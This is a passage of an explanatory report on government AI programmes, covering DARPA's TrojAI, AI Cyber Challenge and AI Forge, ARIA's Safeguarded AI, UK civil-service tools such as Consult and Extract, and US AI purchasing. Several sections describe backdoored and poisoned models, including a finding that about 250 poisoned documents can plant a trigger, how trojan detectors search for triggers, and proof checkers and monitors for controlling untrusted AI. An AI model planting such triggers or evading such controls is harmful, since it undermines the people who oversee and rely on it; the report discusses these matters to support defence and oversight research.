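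TrojAI followed the common task method. NIST gave the teams a large collection of models, some of them with triggers, and each team wrote a detector that NIST then ran on models it had held back. For each model, the detector returned a probability *p* that a trigger was present. It scored −ln *p* if there was one and −ln(1 − *p*) if there was not, and lower scores were better. This penalized confident errors heavily. A detector that always answered 50% scored 0.69, while one that assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer scored 4.6.

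Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change to an input that reliably produced one particular answer. An unusually small change suggested that someone had planted a trigger. Untampered models can also have such weak spots, sometimes called natural trojans, which cause false alarms. The search is even harder for language models because software has to replace whole words and can't adjust them gradually as it can pixels.

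*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists testers from NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Government buyers can call on a lot of expertise, but even a good detector can only give them a reason to reject a model. If it finds nothing, the model may be clean or may contain a kind of trigger the detector does not recognise.

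### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, started a contest to build AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. The aim was to protect ordinary software, whereas GARD and TrojAI were meant to protect AI models. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on open-source programs, and volunteers maintain many of them.

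In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the contest from the organisers' database and the finalists' code. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. For the final, the organisers took 24 real open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in them. They modelled most of these on historical flaws but wrote them anew, so that language models could not recall the answers from their training data. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models, and its system ran unattended for about 143 hours.

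The organisers set the points by how much of a software developer's time a submission would save:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, proving it is real | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links these items for the same flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if a link is wrong |

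Submissions lost value over time and were worth half their points at the deadline. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task according to *r*, the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost 6% of its points at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, which fits a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴. Teams could therefore make some mistakes with little penalty, but lost far more if they submitted guesses in bulk.

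DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for all the teams:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. They also wrote 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs. They did much better than in the semifinal, though the two rounds used different software and rules.

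DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes fixing a flaw look cheaper than it was. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, and the $152 is the cost of each successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on someone else's warning. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 each. That overstates the cost for a user who would run only one system, but both figures leave out the cost of building the systems.

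Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won $4 million. It scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, both security companies. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Georgia Tech, attribute most of the gap to reliability. One task involved Wireshark, a network traffic analyser that took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. The task probably crippled both rivals' systems, which scored little afterwards. Even so, Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. The researchers at Georgia Tech have an interest in how people see the result, but the group also reports that Team Atlanta's own system failed silently on one set of tasks.

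The researchers then tried standard techniques on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on altered inputs until one makes it crash, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, patched 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. A system that had applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models did help with the harder cases, and the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often by reading a recent change to the code and working out what input would exploit it.

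The Claude Code trial cost only about $120 in model fees, but checking its patches took a week of expert labour. A patch can pass the automatic tests and still be wrong, so people who can recognise a faulty patch may turn out to be the scarce resource.

### What happened to the released tools

As a condition of entry, the finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software. *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that the code was hard to use because each system depended on the contest's infrastructure and a particular cloud service, and its parts were difficult to separate. The paper presents a common framework to which Team Atlanta's system was moved. There, the system found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

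DARPA had foreseen some of this and set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. They had to adapt their tools to produce readable reports, because the findings went to human maintainers instead of a scoring program.

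DARPA most wanted to reach operators of power, water and other critical systems, but they have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. The most successful case so far has a government customer, the US health department, which works with Trail of Bits to find flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build a new system for that project because device makers usually supply machine code instead of the readable source code used in the contest.

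### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, which pays universities for research on making advanced AI dependable enough for national security. They work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and now has "Super Intelligence" in its full name. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three strands:

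- **Interpretability** is about finding out why a model acted as it did. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input went along with a decision. DARPA wants methods that identify the cause inside the model and predict what the model will do under stress.
- **Control** is about keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set, and giving operators evidence that those limits hold as the systems grow more capable.
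- **Adversarial robustness** is about withstanding deliberate attack, including attacks on training data, attacks by other AI systems, and attacks on groups of AI agents in which an enemy has already taken over one member.

These challenges continue the work of the earlier programmes. XAI researchers encountered heat maps that were persuasive but unfaithful, and the new challenges include a similar warning that automatic explanations may be fluent but false. TrojAI tried to detect poisoned models, whereas AI Forge researchers are to assume that nobody can fully check a training set drawn from the internet, and to limit the harm a poisoned part of it can do.

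In its request for information from universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The organisers capped each first-round budget at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. Each university may submit one proposal per round, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and teams are expected to publish their results under a permissive open-source licence.

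A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the applications and contracts, and a governing council selects teams to pitch their projects and then chooses the winners. This differs from DARPA's usual practice, in which teams answer to a single programme manager. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months because the models under study could easily become obsolete before a university project of ordinary length ends.

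The first round had closed by late August 2026, when the programme's website listed no active projects. DARPA's page for AI Forge lists no winners. The organisers have since regrouped the challenges for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four strands. The new strand, assurance, covers how people can check scientific results from an AI system whose knowledge exceeds theirs, and how to decide whether a system that was once trustworthy still is.

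AI companies are supposed to supply DARPA's AI Forge programme with resources that universities cannot afford. Eight companies, which DARPA has not named, attended a workshop in January 2026 to help define the challenges. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the DARPA official who runs the programme, has a diagram that shows the companies as scientific advisers and includes credits for frontier models and computing power among the programme's resources. DARPA has not published a figure for these contributions.

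In return, DARPA also tells the companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The government needs their knowledge because few outsiders have worked on models of this size. But NIST's speech tests were credible partly because NIST had no competing product. If the companies help choose the methods the government will later use to judge their models, someone without that interest needs to make the final decisions about the tests.

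### Would companies do this research anyway?

The case for AI Forge is that companies neglect these problems, which "lack immediate commercial payoff". Marge is blunter: "The market will not solve this organically." That was a fair description of GARD's subject in 2019, when few businesses lost money from attacks such as stickers on road signs. It is much less true of AI agents that read a company's email and spend its money, because any firm that sells such agents to a bank needs to keep them within set limits and stop outsiders from hijacking them.

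The companies have done some of the research on which AI Forge builds. The programme's challenge on poisoned training data concerns the danger from a small, constant number of manipulated files. In October 2025 Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text.

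It is difficult to establish how much the companies spend on these problems, because they do not usually report it separately. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ researchers on interpretability and on ways to supervise their own models. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Ten AI Forge projects at the first-round cap would cost $15 million, which would cover only a small part of the cost of training a frontier model, so the programme could not make up for a general lack of effort by the companies, if there were one.

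Companies can also take an interest quickly once a technique works. Within a year of the AI Cyber Challenge final, Anthropic had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI had a similar tool. The contest's finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools were still much cheaper to run. Trail of Bits estimated that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and get little useful information. Trail of Bits has a rival tool to promote, but free software clearly matters to volunteer maintainers who don't have that kind of budget.

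Some of AI Forge's challenges still fit the original premise well. One is tracing a failure that built up over a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. A company has less need for this because it can look inside its own model, which a government customer usually can't do. Another is securing models that keep learning in the field, where an enemy may control some of the data they learn from. DARPA holds that the military benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. A company that disagrees can retrain its model in a data centre instead.

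The better argument for public money is therefore that more people can use the results. A company can keep a useful method secret, apply it only to its own products, or disband the research team when priorities change. Research that universities publish under an open licence remains available to auditors and government buyers. This argument is weaker if companies don't give researchers enough access to current models, because a method that works only on a small, old model is of limited use to buyers.

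### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, opened in 2023. In 2024 it committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by David Dalrymple, a mathematician and programmer. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical proof that an AI system's actions would stay within safe limits. Most methods of checking AI systems rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody tried.

Take software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, one of the kinds of use the programme has in mind. In outline, the approach works like this:

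1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about, such as demand and the weather.
2. They state what must not happen, for instance that the chance of a blackout in a given week must stay below a set level.
3. An AI system designs a controller and writes a proof that it meets the requirement in the model.
4. A separate program checks every step of the proof. If a step fails, the controller does not run.
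5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and hands over to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

The engineers do not have to trust or even understand the AI that designs the controller. Checking a proof is routine even though finding it may take great ingenuity, and the checker can be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly. An untrustworthy AI could waste the engineers' time with invalid proofs, but a sound checker would reject them.

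The most common objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that a proof is about symbols, and that engineers lack the detailed data and the complete theories they would need to extend its guarantee to people, living cells or whole societies. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *ε* be the highest chance of a blackout that the proof allows in any version of the model, and *q* the chance that the real grid behaves like none of those versions. The most that anyone can then say is:

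risk ≤ *ε* + *q*

If *ε* is one in a million and *q* is one in a hundred, the guarantee limits the risk only to about one in a hundred. Strengthening the proof would barely lower that figure without a better model. The proof also would not cover any danger the engineers left out of the requirements in the second step.

Supporters reply that engineers already accept this kind of uncertainty when they verify flight-control software against a model of an aircraft. Engineers can widen the range of conditions the model covers, and the monitor may catch the model's mistakes. This argument seems persuasive for power grids and telephone networks, where the physics is well understood and a backup controller exists. It is much weaker for an assistant that advises people or writes software for any purpose, because nobody knows how to write down everything that would count as harm or predict how people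 will respond. The backup also helps only if the damage happens slowly enough for it to take over.

ARIA divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and trial applications. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, joined as scientific director in August 2024. The agency planned to give £18 million to one new organisation to develop the AI for designing controllers and writing proofs. By late 2025 it appears to have dropped that plan and shifted its attention to the mathematical tools, as commercial models were becoming good at formal proof without its help. The change makes sense for a small agency, which would have struggled to keep up with the companies' models. ARIA is left with helping engineers describe real systems accurately enough for proofs about them to be useful, which is harder to automate.

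## 2023 to 2026: digital agencies that build their own AI tools

Commercial models overtook the plans of the Incubator for AI, as they had those of ARIA, another British agency. The Incubator, a team of engineers in central government, spent about two years on a chat assistant called Redbox and then closed it because software companies were selling better ones. It kept two narrower tools, Consult and Extract, and published detailed tests of both.

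### The Incubator for AI

The Incubator for AI opened in November 2023 and grew out of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office. Laura Gilbert, who had led that team, became the Incubator's first director. She later told EY that the Incubator earned trust by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. It has about 60 staff, most of whom came from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

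The team has moved often. In July 2024 it left the Cabinet Office for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Markson (2024) reported in *Digital bodies move from Cabinet Office to DSIT*. In January 2025 it became part of an enlarged GDS, the digital service agency founded in 2011. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS moves to the culture department and the Cabinet Office becomes responsible for AI adoption across the public sector.

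Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls this a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she points out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which hosts GDS or the Incubator. She also concedes that GDS struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so moving it back there would not obviously have solved the problem.

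### Consult: sorting the public's answers

The British government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, agree a list of common themes, and then read everything and tick the themes that each answer mentions. Consult does much of this with software:

1. A program groups similar answers to each question and proposes a long list of themes.
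2. The policy team edits the list and approves it.
3. A language model reads every answer and assigns one or more of the approved themes.
4. A dashboard shows how common each theme is and lets officials read the original answers.

The largest published test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers to 17 questions, which 125 reviewers checked. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 answers. In the second, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738.

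The evaluators measured agreement with the F1 score. If *P* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found, then:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If Consult assigns theme A to an answer and the reviewer thinks the answer should have A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. Consult's F1 score averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, who left its themes unchanged for 73% of answers. Pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other and chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

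That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw Consult's suggestions before making their own choices. Two people who edit the same draft tend to differ from each other more than either differs from the draft. If each reviewer changed 27% of the suggestions, and they picked which ones independently, both would leave only 53% unchanged (0.73 × 0.73). Consult could therefore score higher than the human pairs without being better than a person who started from a blank form. Reviewers may also have accepted doubtful suggestions to save effort, since the median check took 19 seconds.

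The reviewers overruled Consult when they thought it was wrong. In the first phase, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 on answers submitted through a campaign website, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. The score rose to 0.86 in a smaller second phase. The Incubator for AI does not explain the increase, though a clearer list of themes might account for it.

The order of the themes probably matters more to policy officials than individual answers do. The reviewers' corrections moved the average common theme by half a place in the rankings, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. Consult missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly, as reviewers added 19,047 and removed 6,498. It did equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people, but the evaluators did not test for other kinds of bias.

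They also did not measure how long the whole job would have taken by hand. The UK government says that Consult has supported 38 consultations in 10 departments and saved "tens of thousands of admin hours and millions of pounds", but it gives no calculation. Two smaller trials suggest limits to these savings. According to the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page, Scottish officials found approving the themes mentally demanding, and DSIT staff who used the software on 800 responses still had to read them all to write their report.

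Consult also can't fix a badly designed consultation. Only 14,763 of the 47,983 replies on disability benefits answered the department's own questions, according to Benefits and Work's *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*. The rest used surveys from three other organisations, because the department had not asked about some of its most contested proposals. Benefits and Work campaigns for claimants, but the counts are enough to show that most respondents wanted to discuss issues outside the department's questions.

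### Extract: turning old maps into data

English councils hold decades of planning decisions on paper maps, scans and microfiche. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract using AI to unlock historic planning data* (2025), the housing ministry asked the Incubator for ideas and chose this problem from a list of more than 20. The resulting tool, Extract, handles three kinds of document: conservation areas, which protect the character of a neighbourhood; Article 4 directions, which remove some rights to build without permission; and tree preservation orders.

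A planning officer uploads a scan, and Extract finds the map in it. It uses road and building names to work out where the map belongs, then lines up the streets with those on a modern digital map. It traces the boundary or marks each tree, and converts these shapes to coordinates. It also copies the text and dates. The officer compares the draft with the original, corrects it and downloads the record.

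The Incubator for AI's May 2026 *Extract evaluation* compares the drafts with records people had already made for 413 documents. For areas, the evaluators divided the land inside both the drafted and recorded boundaries by the land inside either one, and counted a draft as good if the result was at least 80%.

| Document | Number tested | What counts as a good draft | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
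| Conservation area | 211 | At least 80% overlap | 81–89% |
| Article 4 direction | 80 | At least 80% overlap | 40–58% |
| Tree preservation order | 122 | At least 80% of trees and zones near the right place | 58–72% |

Extract did worst with old maps and open country, where it had few landmarks to match. It was also inconsistent. When the evaluators ran every document three times, Extract produced a good draft every time for 64% of documents, never for 22%, and only on some runs for 14%. They concluded that Extract often produces a good draft but "is not suitable to be an automated solution".

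The tool was more accurate than people at recording the date of a tree preservation order. It was correct in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records, mostly because people had left the field empty.

A record takes between 15 minutes and two hours to make by hand. Extract drafts one in about two minutes, and officers took another 5 to 20 minutes to check a good draft, a saving of 60–80%. About two-thirds of drafts are good. The evaluators cautiously assumed that poor drafts save no time and estimated the overall saving at 40–55%. A council with 600 documents would need about 260 hours instead of 515. But all the test documents already had digital records, and documents that nobody has converted yet may be harder. Few people took part in the timed sessions, and the Incubator for AI says it has low confidence in the time savings.

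The UK government had reported a larger time saving a year earlier, saying that Extract could do one to two hours' work in under a minute, but that figure left out the time spent checking. England has an estimated 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents, and councils have published 20–25% of them on the national platform. At the rates in the evaluation, using Extract on the rest would bring a one-time saving of roughly 70,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's full-time work.

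The data is supposed to bring the larger benefit. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), which announced that every council in England could use the tool, predicts more accurate applications and quicker decisions. Nobody has measured these effects yet.

### The AI Exemplars and the £45 billion

Extract was one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of projects that the government launched in 2025. Officials were to look for promising uses of AI, pilot them and expand the ones that worked. GDS said that some of the projects would fail. GDS's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) describes projects that departments ran, shared tools that GDS built, and products from industry, such as software that drafts hospital discharge summaries.

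In June 2026 GDS reported in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* that departments could run pilots well enough, but that expanding them was "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to prove value early, buy what they needed and make their data usable, and departments repeatedly did similar work in parallel. GDS decided to support a few large projects instead of many small ones. This seems sensible for shared problems such as contracts and security, but a large project is harder to stop, as GDS had found with Verify.

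The lessons contain little evidence about savings. GDS reports that AI tools had summarised over 150,000 meetings in the probation service, but not how much time officers saved or how often they had to correct a summary.

The UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* (2025) says open-source AI could help unlock "up to £45 billion in productivity gains". The figure comes from a January 2025 government review, which estimated what the public sector might gain each year from fully digitising its services. It is a forecast, and much of it depends on replacing old systems and paper forms, with or without AI.

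A large consultation costs about £100,000 to analyse, according to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*. Even if all 600 consultations each year cost that much and Consult made the analysis free, the government would save £60 million a year, a little over 0.1% of £45 billion.

### Trials of bought assistants

While the Incubator was building Redbox, departments were testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office software. In late 2024, GDS gave it to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. The trial had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

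The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) evaluated Copilot more closely during the same months and found less benefit. Some of the staff who held its 1,000 licences kept diaries, and evaluators watched a small group do set tasks. DBT's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) also describes the diary method for Redbox. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Most users were satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

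The department could easily have missed a small gain, because it had no good measure of its total output. A later evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions compared users with staff who had no licence and estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, though this too relied on what staff reported. All three trials used software from 2024 or early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

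Large purchases still went ahead. Horton (2025) reported in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that HMRC, the tax authority, started with 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026. Based on its pilot, the projected saving was two million hours a year. Across 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or about 11 minutes per working day. This is small compared with the other estimates, but it is still a projection.

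GDS ran a similar trial of AI coding assistants. It offered 2,500 licences, and public bodies took up about half, according to GDS's *AI coding assistant trial*. DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* based the figure in its title on users' own estimates that they saved 56 minutes a day. The programmers who took a licence were probably the keenest, so others might save less.

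### Singapore, Japan and France

Other governments have built assistants too, and they publish more about how many people use them than about what the users gain.

| | Singapore | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | GovTech | Digital Agency | Interministerial Digital Directorate (DINUM) |
| Main tool | Pair, a chat assistant; AIBots, for making chatbots from an office's own documents | Gennai, a platform for chat and specialised tools | Albert, then an assistant that uses Mistral's models |
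| Reach | Tens of thousands of officials by 2025 | About 950 of the agency's 1,200 staff in its first three months | A trial with about 10,000 officials from late 2025 |
| Published evidence | Mostly user numbers and staff's own accounts | Usage counts and a staff survey | Trials, including one that did not lead to national use |

GovTech had the easiest start because it already employed engineers and ran shared systems for the ministries. Officials can use AIBots to turn a set of guidance notes into a chatbot without commissioning a project.

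Japan's Digital Agency opened Gennai to its own staff in May 2025. They used it more than 65,000 times by the end of July, or roughly once per user per working day. This is promising, but staff at a digital agency are more likely than most officials to try new software. The agency planned to extend Gennai to more than 100,000 officials across the ministries during 2026, which would be a much better test of whether officials in general would use it.

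France's digital directorate first ran openly available models on government computers. It tried Albert with advisers in France Services centres, where people get help with benefits, tax and other paperwork. Ministers had promised to extend it to all the centres, but the directorate did not do so. It has since moved closer to buying AI tools, by putting a French company's models in its own office software. The directorate's AI team and the Incubator have met twice to discuss their work.

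### Build or buy?

Shahrukh Wani, who helped write a guide based on the Incubator's experience, argues for building in-house because the team carries what it learns from one project to the next. In *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026), he estimates that an Incubator engineer on a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year with pension and overheads, while a consultant from a large firm would cost £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days.

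Engineers look cheaper than consultants on these figures, but the alternative to building a general assistant is buying licences. If a licence costs £300 a year and a team of ten engineers costs £1.7 million, the team's product would need more than 5,600 users to be cheaper, even if the models behind it were free. Redbox had just over 6,000 users when it closed, so the Incubator could not expect to save much by continuing. The commercial products were also improving faster, which Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) attributes to competition between suppliers.

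Control is a better reason for an agency to build its own tools. DBT started with Redbox's code and continued developing it after the Incubator stopped. It turned its version, now called DBT Assist, from a general chatbot into a set of tools for particular jobs, including one that checks the argument and evidence in papers for ministers. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), who built the product, say the most valuable tools fit a profession's work and connect to the department's systems. Their evidence for the product's value is mainly what users told them. Still, a company is unlikely to write software for a single department's paperwork without a contract.

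Tools built for a narrow task can also be shut down. The Incubator's Caddy helped Citizens Advice staff find guidance while answering the public's questions. In early tests on 1,000 calls, it halved response times, and 80% of its answers needed no changes. But in a May 2026 letter, a minister listed Caddy among the pilots that DSIT had closed, along with Redbox, the parliamentary search tool Parlex and Medguard, a tool for pharmacists. He said newer, widely available platforms had superseded several of them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He also announced a pause to a strategy that was meant to tell departments when to build and when to buy.

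The Incubator relied on companies for the most expensive part of its tools, the AI models. *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025) reported, from a freedom of information request, that Consult and Parlex ran on OpenAI's models, and Redbox on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Owning the surrounding software makes it easier for the government to switch models, but it still depends on companies to supply them. A £2 million contract that the Cabinet Office announced in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) may reduce this dependence. Over 18 months, the British company Doubleword is to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on computers in the UK for government use.

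The Incubator also loses people to the companies it buys from. Its former staff work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it advertises this to recruits. Some have gone to the NHS and the justice ministry, where the public still benefits from what they know. A small team can cope with regular departures if it documents its code and tests, but a department that relies on one of the team's tools needs someone to maintain that tool for years.

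Building an AI tool in-house seems worthwhile when the task is specific to government, the volume is high and officials can check the output, as they can with Extract. General chat and summarising are not specific to government. Even a department that only buys AI tools needs a few engineers who could build them, because they know what to test.

### Registers and impact assessments

The public can judge these tools only if departments say which ones they use. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form in which a public body explains what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. It became compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people.

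Departments were slow to comply. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, although 37% of the 87 public bodies in an official survey had said in autumn 2023 that they already used AI. Nobody can calculate an exact compliance rate, because the government has not published a list of all the tools that need a record. In a letter of May 2026, the minister said the compulsory rollout was still under way.

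The records also vary in how much they reveal. In its record for Redbox, DSIT describes the tool's scope as "wide and far reaching" and leaves users to decide how to use it. That description is accurate for a chatbot, but readers can learn little from it about whether anyone relied on Redbox for decisions that affected the public.

Canada requires more under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since April 2020 to new federal systems that make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale is one level, from I to IV. The system may make the final decision on its own at levels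 I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV.

A department can lower its risk score by taking precautions, such as consulting people and testing its data. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, its score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% would then fall to about 47%, which moves it from level III to level II and removes the need for a human decision. But the department fills in the form itself, so it has a reason to score itself generously.

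Canada's compliance is as hard to measure as Britain's. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University counted 303 automated tools in federal use, while the government had published 18 assessments. That is 6% of the number of tools, but the true compliance rate must be higher because many of the tools make no decisions about individuals or are older than the directive. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions, which auditors can now use to check which systems should have had an assessment.

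## 2025 to 2026: the US civil government buys AI in bulk

In early 2025 the US government broke up the two central teams that had helped its agencies build software and judge suppliers. That summer it began offering every federal agency chatbots from the leading AI companies for a dollar or less.

### The end of 18F and the US Digital Service

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk. He moved the team out of the White House budget office and ordered it to modernise federal technology "to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". In February its new managers dismissed about 40 of the existing staff. Another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services.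 Musk called them political holdovers who had refused to return to the office.

GSA then eliminated 18F, its internal team of consultants, telling the roughly 90 staff by email on 1 March 2025 that they would all lose their jobs. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran 18F's parent division, wrote that the agency had identified 18F as "non-critical". Former staff replied in a public letter that 18F had been doing exactly the work DOGE claimed to want. They also said GSA had locked them out of their computers before they could hand over their projects.

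18F's early losses were a reason to change how it charged for its work rather than close it, although GSA could have made a stronger case for closure by citing them. Closing 18F also removed people who had taught agencies to write tenders, five months before GSA started selling AI to the whole government.

The government was recruiting technologists again by December 2025, when its personnel office announced the US Tech Force. The Tech Force was to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Technology companies were to lend managers and consider the recruits for jobs afterwards. The group was to be much larger than 18F and the old Digital Service combined, but its recruits would have less experience of government buying, and some would hope to work for the suppliers whose products they assessed.

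### OneGov and the one-dollar offers

GSA started OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate once with each large technology company on behalf of all agencies, which had often paid different prices for the same software. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, argued for the approach in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, asking whether people would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services or one do it for everybody.

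A OneGov agreement sets a price and standard terms but does not oblige anyone to buy. Each agency places its own order, usually through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the catalogue, and their makers began to undercut one another's prices. The last column below comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title follows Trump's order to use the term "super intelligence".

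| Supplier | Introductory price | Price on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |

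Ask Sage, a smaller company that sells government customers a platform for using AI models, challenged the first offers before GAO, which hears disputes over federal contracts. According to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, Ask Sage argued that $1 per agency could not be a reasonable commercial price because comparable products cost $20 to $35 per user per month. It also objected that GSA had bought through a reseller, Carahsoft, although OneGov was meant to bring direct deals with manufacturers. According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), Ask Sage's founder said the $1 price covered only the chat interface and agencies would pay regular fees for secure models.

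Ask Sage's complaint about prices was fair, although the company stood to lose customers to rivals that were almost giving their products away. Federal purchasing rules warn officials about "buying-in", in which a company bids below cost and expects to recover the money later through higher prices or follow-on contracts.

### From a dollar to a bill for tokens

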